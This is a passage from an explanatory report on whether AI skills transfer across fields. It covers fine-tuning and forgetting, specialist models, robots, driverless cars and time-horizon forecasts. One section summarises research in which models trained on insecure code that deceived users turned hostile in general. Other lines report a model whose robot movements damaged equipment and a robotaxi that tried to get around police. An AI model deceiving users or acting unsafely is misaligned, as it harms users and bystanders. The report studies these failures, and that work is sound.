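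Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and also pushes it away from wrong ones. To separate these two effects, the researchers tested a method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers. It preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used right and wrong answers from outside sources did about as badly as ordinary imitation. Learning from answers the model already gives is therefore what protects old skills.

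They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct solution closest to the original model. The proof measures KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the original, and that version predicted forgetting slightly less well (93% in the small network).

The result doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning preserves old skills. In an experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown cut a model's coding score from 70% to 24%. That training may have moved the model far from its starting point, or changed how it presented its code. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old skills, or whether the relation holds in the largest models.

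### Ways to limit forgetting

One way to limit forgetting is to add a KL divergence penalty to the objective, so that the model loses some reward as its outputs move away from the original model's. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. Either penalty slows new learning if it is too strong.

The simplest remedy is to mix old data into the new training, as in the last row of the example with two parameters. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Adam Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) tested this on networks that had already learned from a large collection of English text. Old text made up 5% of the training mixture when the new data was a different English collection, and 25% when it was German. Together with changes to the size of the training steps, this performed roughly as well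 as retraining on all the data from scratch. For a fixed amount of training, using 25% old text means the network trains on a quarter less German. The method also requires the old data, which companies that release models often keep private.

A developer can also leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on module. *LoRA*, a common method, trains two thin tables for each large table of parameters and uses their product as a correction to it. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the thin tables might be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, so a company can keep one general model and a separate module for each specialised task.

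*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Dan Biderman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this protection reduces learning. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model solved about 26% of HumanEval problems when all its parameters were trained, but about 22% with one of the larger add-on modules. Full training had reached 22% after only four billion tokens. The model with the module kept more of its common sense and science knowledge. The module therefore suits tasks close to what the model already does, while full training is better when the model has a lot to learn.

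### Programming contests

Even if a specialised model forgets nothing important, a later general model may overtake it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares OpenAI's general reasoning models with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that the company prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

To build o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then designed a procedure for using the 50 submissions the contest allowed per problem. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The system ran them on model-generated test inputs, grouped programs with identical outputs, and ranked the groups with a learned score and other checks. It submitted the best candidates in turn, starting with the hardest part.

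The ratings below come from simulated contests on the site Codeforces, and show how much each step contributed.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialising clearly worked, since o1-ioi ended 541 points above o1. Three-quarters of that gain came from the selection procedure, which was part of the software around the network. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. It would have scored 156 if it had chosen randomly among its programs.

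o3 later scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It also had 50 submissions per problem, but it used a much simpler rule, submitting the programs on which it had spent the most computation. During training, it had learned to do some of the checking that engineers had built for o1-ioi. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its answers with those of a fast one.

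This suggests that the hand-built part of a specialised system can quickly become obsolete. It doesn't show that general training beats specialised training with the same resources, because o3 was a newer model with more reinforcement learning, some of it on code. A similar hand-built procedure can still help a weaker general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used grouping, ranking and taking turns between groups to bring the freely available gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

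### A model built for finance

The financial data company Bloomberg specialised much earlier in training, by pre-training a new model on its own archive of financial documents combined with general text. The model, described in *BloombergGPT* (2023), had 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training it cost $2.67 million, and notes that such a model quickly becomes outdated as markets change.

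Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4, using Bloomberg's published scores. The last column gives the result of a much smaller model trained for that one task. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |
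| Judging the tone of financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 had its largest lead on questions about accounts, which require several steps of arithmetic. BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names, and GPT-NeoX, an older general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, matched BloombergGPT on that task.

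Bloomberg's financial data still seems to have helped. On the questions about accounts, BloombergGPT beat BLOOM, a general model of the same period with 176 billion parameters, by 43.4 to 36.3. But general models had improved by much more than that by the time of GPT-4. Since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, we can't tell how much of its lead came from scale and how much from better training.

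The small models did best at attaching fixed labels to text, but their scores could drop sharply when they had trained on a different kind of text. The one that scored 82.7 at finding names had trained on similar financial agreements. When Li and colleagues used a version trained on a general collection, it scored 17.2, far below GPT-4. A general model may therefore be safer if the documents are likely to change.

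### Small models in biology

In molecular biology, small models have beaten much larger ones. R&D World picks out two examples from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report: MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, and GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million.

Both rely on an *alignment*, which places related sequences from many species side by side with matching positions lined up. If a position in the genome has the same letter in almost every mammal, a change there is probably harmful, because evolution has kept removing such changes. If two positions in a protein tend to change together, they may touch when the protein folds. A model that receives the alignment as an input can read these patterns directly, while a model without one has to store them in its parameters during training, which takes a very large network.

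Akiyama, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling down protein language modeling with MSA Pairformer* that their model beat ESM2-15B, which has about 135 times as many parameters, by six percentage points at predicting which parts of a protein touch. They also found that models without alignments became worse at predicting the effects of mutations as they got larger. *Reverse Distillation* describes a broader version of this problem, in which mid-sized protein models often outperform the largest in their family.

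GPN-Star learns by predicting hidden letters of DNA from the surrounding letters, the same region in other species, and the species' family tree. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model, at telling harmful mutations from harmless ones. GPN-Star did better both in the parts of genes that code for proteins and in the rest of the genome. It trained for several days on eight chips, while Evo 2 trained for several months on more than 2,000 newer chips.

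Data from more distant relatives did not always help. Ye and colleagues trained separate versions of their model on vertebrates, mammals and primates. The vertebrate version was best for many mutations in protein-coding regions, which evolution has long preserved. The mammal and primate versions were better outside those regions, where the function of DNA changes faster. This fits the theory of transfer, which predicts that data from a distant species helps only where the same rules still apply.

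Still, a broader model sometimes beat a narrower one. GPN-Star also beat three models designed for promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. However, models built only for proteins did slightly better than GPN-Star on laboratory measurements of mutated proteins.

These results suggest that the right input and design matter more than size. ESM2 and Evo 2 are also biology models, so the results don't show whether a specialist beats a general chatbot. The small models also give up some flexibility. GPN-Star needs an alignment for every prediction and is less suited to mutations that insert or delete DNA, which Evo 2 can process naturally.

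### Chess

Chess has long been the clearest case of a specialist's advantage. Players' strength is usually given as an *Elo rating*, in which the difference between two players predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

A player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the game points. Ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, because each depends on the opponents and the rules. For example, OpenAI's o3, set to a low level of reasoning, peaked at about 758 in *LLM CHESS* (2025) against weakened versions of a chess engine. In a 2025 event on Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions, its estimated rating on the human scale was 1,686, according to Chessdom.

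Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that the best language model on one public chess leaderboard by April 2026 was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a rating of 1,869. That is the level of a good club player. The dedicated engine Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3,653 on a list for chess programs in March, according to *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026). If the two ratings were on the same scale, Gemini would score about one point in 29,000 games against Stockfish. Language models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

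Thinking time can't explain the gap between chess engines and language models. The Kaggle event allowed up to 60 minutes per move, according to Jacobs's *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*, but Stockfish is extremely strong with a twentieth of a second. Search explains more of the gap, because a chess engine can examine a huge number of possible continuations before it moves, whereas a language model has to write out each line it considers. Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with search, much as AlphaZero does. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Lichess (Blitz)* collects ratings from 2024, all measured against other programs on the same site.

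| Player | Search | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds | 2,940 |
| Stockfish 16 | 0.05 seconds | 2,713 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulated continuations | 2,620 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Network's own evaluation only | 2,318 |
| Chess network with 270 million parameters | None | 2,299 |

Search added about 300 points to Leela's rating. But even without search, the last network reached 2,895 against people, the level of the world's best players. Most of the gap between language models and engines must therefore come from something other than search.

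The training objective is the most likely explanation. A model that learns to predict text is rewarded for predicting the move a player made, even if it was a blunder, so in a game between beginners the best prediction is often a bad move. A chess network instead learns which moves are good, from the results of games or from a strong engine's evaluations. The type of network used in chatbots can also play very well if it is trained for chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained one such network, a Llama model, on chess, and it reached an estimated rating of 2,630, compared with about 1,750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned from general text.

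Even a language model trained on chess can play badly. An earlier GPT-2 model trained on chess lost every match against the weakest version of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves. An engine stores the position exactly, but a language model usually has to work out where the pieces are from the text, and one mistake can ruin every later move. The Kaggle event made this harder by not giving the models a list of legal moves.

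General training improves a model's chess, but slowly. Google reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that its Gemini 3 models were much stronger than the previous generation. It also stated in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that dedicated engines would certainly beat every leading language model. The gap hardly matters to someone who only wants a good move, because a general model that can run software can use Stockfish, although the Kaggle rules prohibited this.

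### Which conditions favour a specialist

A stable objective gives developers time to benefit from the work of specialising. Chess has had the same rules for centuries, and success is easy to define. The Spectator describes Stockfish as the result of decades of small improvements in one narrow niche. By contrast, the software around o1-ioi was useful only until the next generation of models, and BloombergGPT's knowledge of markets began to go out of date when its training ended.

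Specialised models also have an advantage when the data is unlike ordinary text. General models are trained on a lot of text about company accounts, so Bloomberg's archive gave its model only a modest advantage. Their training data contains far less aligned DNA, and even a very capable language model that is good at genetics may have no efficient way to use an alignment of a hundred genomes.

A specialised model can be the better choice when time or money is tight, even if a general model is more accurate. Suppose a company can classify headlines with a general model for $0.001 each, or spend $20,000 building a small specialised model that does it for $0.0001 each. The small model pays for itself after about 22 million headlines. If the general model's price falls to $0.0002, that rises to 200 million. Falling prices can therefore remove the case for specialising even if the small model stays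 just as good.

General models have the advantage when requests vary or labelled examples are scarce. They also do well when the hard part of a job is a skill many fields share, such as arithmetic or checking one's own work, because every improvement in that skill also helps with the job.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Specialised training can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained chatbots on examples in which an assistant answered every request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, compared with never before the training.

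According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the request presented insecure code as educational.

Training on code gave the models a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way, that spread to conversations that had nothing to do with code. This looks like very far transfer, but a disposition differs from a skill. The educational version shows this difference most clearly. Both groups of models practised writing insecure code, so if the skill had caused the change, both should have become hostile. The two groups' training examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which deceived its users in one case and helped them in the other.

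A disposition can spread more easily than a skill because the model can already produce both the behaviour and its opposite. A chatbot trained on a huge amount of text can write cruel advice as well as kind advice, and its earlier training made kind advice far more likely. A fairly small change to the network can shift that balance for every subject at once, but it couldn't teach the chatbot a language missing from its training text, because the network doesn't already contain the words and grammar.

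*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would make it a form of forgetting. But forgetting alone can't explain why training on secure code didn't cause the same harm, so the content of the examples must also matter.

A change in disposition can raise a model's test scores and look like a new skill if the model had been failing to use what it knew, as with the Qwen model that improved at mathematics after random rewards. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the model on material that it could not have learned before the specialised training began.

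## Does skill learned from text carry over to robots and cars?

A robot whose network first learned from text and images is much better at following unfamiliar instructions and handling unfamiliar objects. This training doesn't teach it new movements. It has to learn those from other robots, simulation or, to some extent, videos of people. The best general language models can now control a robot arm directly, but they are slow and imprecise. Driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, and their remaining problems come mostly from rare situations.

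### What a body changes

A chatbot can take a minute to answer, but a robot has to keep sending commands to its motors while things around it move. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, control most of their robots with 50 commands a second and one heavier type with 20. Running their five-billion-parameter network separately for each command would be difficult, so it produces 50 commands at once. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a newer batch.

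A robot can also carry only limited computing hardware. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) ran their largest network, with 55 billion parameters, in a data centre that the robot contacted over the internet. This network produced one to three commands a second, while a version with five billion parameters produced about five a second.

Data is scarce because someone usually has to record it on a real machine. The robot data for RT-2 came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of just over a million recorded attempts at tasks. If each attempt had 100 commands of eight tokens, the total would be about 0.8 billion tokens, compared with 2.8 trillion for the English text in the collection used to study multilingual training.

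Finally, a robot can't undo its mistakes, whereas a failed proof wastes only computing time. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that they had to stop testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real robots because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment.

### Turning words into movements

Most general-purpose robot networks are now *vision-language-action models*. To build one, developers take a network pre-trained on text and images and train it further to output motor commands. The name comes from RT-2, a Google DeepMind model.

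RT-2 writes each command as eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three its rotation, one the opening of the gripper, and one indicates whether the task is finished. All but the finish signal have 256 possible values. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way along a line, each step would be a little under a millimetre, and 128 would mean almost no movement. The network receives a camera image and an instruction, and learns to predict the numbers that a person steering the robot would have produced, so its objective is still to predict the next token.

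Brohan and colleagues kept the original web data in the training mixture. This gave better results in unfamiliar situations than training on robot data alone, probably because the network retained more of what it had learned before. π0.7 has a newer design in which a four-billion-parameter vision-language network passes information to a smaller network that outputs motor commands directly rather than as text.

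In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues separated understanding of instructions from physical skill. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, a network of only 35 million parameters trained on the same robot data.

| Test | RT-2 compared with RT-1 |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the robot training | About the same |
| New objects, backgrounds and rooms | About twice as successful |
| Instructions that need other knowledge, such as "move apple to 3" | More than three times as successful |

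To move an apple to the number 3, RT-2 has to recognise the numeral, which its robot training never required, but it can reuse a movement from that training. It learned where to put the apple from web data. Its skill at picking things up still came entirely from robot data, and Brohan and colleagues saw no new movements.

RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so size may explain part of its advantage. O'Neill and colleagues controlled for size by comparing two networks of five billion parameters, trained on the same robot data. One started from parameters pre-trained on web text and images, and the other from random parameters. In tests with new objects and surroundings, the pre-trained network succeeded 47% of the time and the other 1%. This is strong evidence that learning from text and images helps a robot, at least when robot data is too scarce to train a large network from scratch.

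### One network for many bodies

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) presents Gato, a DeepMind network trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same parameters. Gato received and produced everything as a sequence of tokens, including images, words, button presses and the forces applied at a robot's joints. The context determined which kind of output came next. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and learned by supervised training on data collected in advance.

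Gato is a single network trained on many tasks, whereas AlphaZero used one method to train a separate network for each game. Gato shows that one network can learn very different skills, but not that learning to write captions made it better at stacking blocks. To test that, researchers have to compare a network trained on all the tasks with one trained only on stacking blocks.

O'Neill and colleagues did this for robots. Their full collection covers 22 types of robot, and they trained on data from nine types of robot arm. The results depended on how much data each robot already had. On five small datasets, a 35-million-parameter network trained on the combined data did better than each laboratory's own method in four cases, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. On large datasets, the same network did worse than one trained only on data from the robot being tested:

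| Robot and place of test | Small network, that robot's data | Small network, combined data | Large network, combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The large network, a version of RT-2 with 55 billion parameters, avoided most of this loss. Pre-training on text likewise hurt Hernandez and colleagues' small networks when there was plenty of Python code to train on.

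The clearest gain came when Google's robot attempted tasks that appeared only in data from another robot, the WidowX arm. RT-2 succeeded 27% of the time when its robot data came only from Google's robot, and 76% when it trained on the combined data. Removing the WidowX data from the combined set lowered the rate to 43%, so that data must have produced much of the improvement. Unlike web data, then, data from other robots can extend what a robot can do.

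The combined data did not improve RT-2's performance on new objects, backgrounds and rooms, where it scored 62% with Google's robot data and 61% with the combined data. RT-2 already handled these well because it had been trained on web images. O'Neill and colleagues tested only robots that were in the training data, so their results don't show whether skill transfers to a new robot.

### From human hands to robot arms

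People do far more physical work than robots, so videos of people could solve the shortage of robot data. But hands look and move differently from grippers, which makes it difficult to use these videos. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treated people as one more type of robot. Volunteers wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software tracked their hands in three dimensions. The network learned to predict the path of each hand just as it predicted the path of a gripper. It used only robot data to learn when to close the gripper, because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open.

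The researchers collected 14 hours of video in all and mixed it equally with robot data from the most similar task. In each test, one important feature of the task appeared only in the videos.

| Task | Covered only in the human videos | Score without videos | Score with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
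| Packing eggs into two cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The videos helped only if the network had already trained on varied robot data. They did not help when the network had no robot pre-training, or when that pre-training had a quarter of the usual variety. As the variety increased, the network's internal representations of human and robot movements became more alike, which may be why it could then learn from both.

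For eggs and the dresser, the videos worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. For clearing tables, the robot's own data was much better. None of these tasks required a new kind of movement. The robot could already pick up an egg, for example, and only had to learn which carton it belonged in. But the videos also helped the robot carry out steps, not just choose them. On the spice rack and the dresser, the network first named the next step and then carried it out, and it did best when both stages had learned from the videos. When only the first stage had learned from them, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by reaching for a bottle it had already put away.

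Ai and colleagues tested the transfer of a harder physical skill. Almost all their data on folding laundry came from small, light robots, and none came from the UR5e, a pair of longer, heavier industrial arms. The π0.7 network folded T-shirts with the UR5e in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators steered the same arms by remote control and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. They had also never folded a shirt with these arms and would probably have improved with practice, so this only compares first attempts.

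Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to approach the cloth, but on the UR5e the network lowered it straight down, which suits the larger arms better. A second network improved the results by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. It had learned from web images and videos, so part of the improvement came from data outside robotics.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. These new tasks are mostly short. When the researchers simply asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it failed, but it could do the job if a person talked it through each step. They also admit that, with so much training data, they can't be sure which tasks are really new. In a controlled comparison, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data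 reduced success at new tasks much more than removing a random fifth did.

### Language models at the controls

General language models have recently become good enough to control a robot without training on robot data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, GPT-6 Astra received three camera images and the position of the arms, then output the next position for each hand. Ordinary motion-planning software with no learned skills moved the arms there.

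Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, which put it ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of those models.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 2% |
| Generalisation to varied conditions | 31% | 11% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% |
| Many steps | 8% | 20% |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |

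Astra did far better than the specialised models when the robot had to work out what to do, but worse when success depended on accurate movement. It arranged number tiles to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model managed more than 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised model. Astra also had the advantage of a written description of each task and how it was scored, which the other models didn't have.

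Astra did worse when shown an example of the task. Its success rate on a subset of tasks fell from 23% to 18% with images of a successful attempt, and to 13% with a text description. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra already understood most of the tasks, so an example couldn't help much, and that it may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout.

Some of Astra's imprecision came from the software around it. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra all earlier images from the attempt, stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that it could look again, added estimates of the distance to objects, and let it calculate positions with code. On a smaller set of attempts at the same 42 tasks, its overall score, which includes partial credit, rose from 29.7 to 50.3. Its score for precision tasks rose from 13 to 29, slightly above DM0.5's score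 in the full test. Once Astra had the distance estimates, its gripper closed on nothing much less often.

Astra therefore had more usable skill than its first results suggested, but it was still weak at physical execution. In a small trial reported in *VICTR* (2026), which describes a robot model that learns from examples, Astra likewise planned capably but moved less reliably than specialised models.

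Speed is a larger obstacle for tasks that need real-time control. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 calls to the model, each taking about 40 seconds, for a total of more than two and a half hours. The simulator paused during each call so that the robot wouldn't fall over, but a real robot can't be paused this way. The team also tried having Astra choose targets and prepare each grasp, and a specialised model carry out the movement. This combination succeeded 48% of the time on one set of RoboDojo tasks.

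### Practice in simulation

Simulation can provide practice without wear or danger. In Lee's account, the robotics company Figure collected years of simulated walking in a few hours, and the trained network then worked on a real robot without changes. This transfer is easier because the floor doesn't react to the robot, and because developers can vary the floor's friction and the robot's weight in simulation enough that real conditions fall within the range the network has practiced on.

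Skill at handling objects transfers less well because the forces involved are hard to simulate. Besides the hammer, Lee gives the examples of a rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon, none of which anyone can simulate accurately enough to train a robot. The alternatives are to pay people to steer robots or demonstrate the work, or to let an unskilled robot improve on the job. Both are far slower and more expensive than simulation.

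Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* that some handling skills transfer anyway. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available reasoning model, by reinforcement learning in two simulators, rewarding it only when it completed the task. They then had it control a real two-armed robot of a type missing from its training. The trained model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials that involved picking up objects or pushing three blocks into a straight row, compared with none for the original model.

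With only 30 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The model had also practised both kinds of task in simulation, so the new elements were the robot and the real-world setting. But a version trained only on other tasks, with a simulated one-armed robot, still succeeded in seven of the 30 trials.

This is consistent with Lee's point about forces, because the skill that has to transfer is mostly making a series of decisions, which depend less on exact forces. The model decides only where the hand should go next, and the robot's own controller works out how to move the joints. Picking up a solid object or pushing a block also leaves more room for error than hammering a nail, and the model can look at the result after each move and try again.

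In simulation, Tang and colleagues also compared their model with published results for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that learned by imitating demonstrations.

| Test | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Same instruction, with objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New instruction in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

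π0.5 was better at what it had practised, but when it received a new instruction in a familiar scene, it tended to carry out the old task. The other model had kept the ability to read an instruction and reason about it. It had also kept its other skills, with no measurable change on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. The two robot models differ in size and starting point as well, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

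To achieve this flexibility, the model reasons for about 4.3 seconds before each move, even on very fast hardware. When set to reason less, it needs only 1.1 seconds, but its success rate on the training tasks drops from 74% to 22%. A skill that depends on long reasoning can therefore transfer to a robot that sorts objects on a table but still be useless in a machine that has to react immediately.

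### Driving and the rare mistake

A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 120 metres in 4.3 seconds, so a driving system can't simply hand control to a slow reasoning model. But it can use what such models have learned. For example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and shares a parent company with Google, trained Google's Gemini model to write a car's planned path as text in *EMMA* (2024), much as RT-2 writes motor commands. Training the model on planning, object detection and road mapping together improved its performance on all three. However, EMMA used only cameras, could process only a few images at a time and needed a lot of computing power.

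In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a more practical approach that splits the work between two parts. A fast part combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. A slower part, trained with the help of Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. General models supply knowledge of what things are and what they imply, but the driving system still needs its own training to measure distances and speeds exactly, predict what other road users will do, and respond within a fraction of a second.

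A self-driving system also has to be more reliable than AI needs to be in most other uses. If it fails once every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 30 miles a day would see about one failure a year, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day would have 100 failures every day. METR found that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software has grown slowly compared with AI's progress in other fields, and the need for such high reliability may be one reason.

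Rare errors are also hard to measure. If the chance of a fatal crash is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For human drivers in the United States, *p* is roughly one in 100 million. At that rate, the chance of having no fatal crash falls to 5% after about 300 million miles, so a system would have to drive that far without one to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and their software changed many times during those miles.

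Ordinary crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is better. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American institute funded by car insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study covered 50 million miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024, according to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, although Austin was an exception to the overall pattern. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes.

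These averages can hide problems in unusual situations. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because their software could let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. The next month, the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to the industry about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

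The problem at closures came up again in November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

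If the cars failed to recognise what the cones and police cars meant, a model trained on text and images could help, because that kind of knowledge transfers well. If they recognised the closure but chose the wrong manoeuvre, they would need more practice in such situations, which are rare on real roads and involve people whose reactions are hard to simulate.

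## What does partial transfer imply for forecasts of broad gains?

When skill transfers only partially, the forecast for each skill depends on how far it is behind the leading ones and how quickly it is improving. With full transfer, a forecaster could measure AI's progress in one field and expect the same progress everywhere. A skill that starts far behind the leading ones may reach the same level only a few years after them if it improves at the same pace, but decades after them if it improves more slowly.

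### Time horizons in different fields

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR first measured time horizons in software and research, where they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applies the same idea to nine existing benchmarks from a wider range of fields.

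In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. In computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

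P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. METR adds an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions. On its own tasks, β averaged about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon should then complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

For many benchmarks only an overall score was public, so METR assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. The estimate can be far off when scores are high. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model completes 95% of them. The model's horizon is five hours if β is 0.6, but 55 minutes if β is 1.2. METR found an error of this kind when it tried this method on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a high β.

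The human times were often rough too. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 mathematics questions, and for programming puzzles he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. The Tesla figures come from a website that collects drivers' reports of how far they went before having to take over, and drivers may use the software mainly where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year may not be typical of self-driving.

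The estimates are imprecise even for METR's own software tasks. A January 2026 note published by METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The long-run growth rate is more certain than any single estimate, because horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019.

The choice of which fields to measure is a bigger problem for a forecast of broad gains. Researchers tend to build benchmarks for tasks that are easy to score and that models will soon be able to do, which leaves out fields where progress is slow. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in METR's comparison. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Anson Ho, 2025) repeats Tamay Besiroglu's example of how misleading one field can be. Judged on chess alone, AI would already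 have had a time horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s.

In a reply to Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to real economic work would be harder for AI by a constant factor, but that AI would improve on them at a similar rate. Another reader expected slower improvement. When AI could do most kinds of work depends heavily on which of them is right.

### Computer use since 2025

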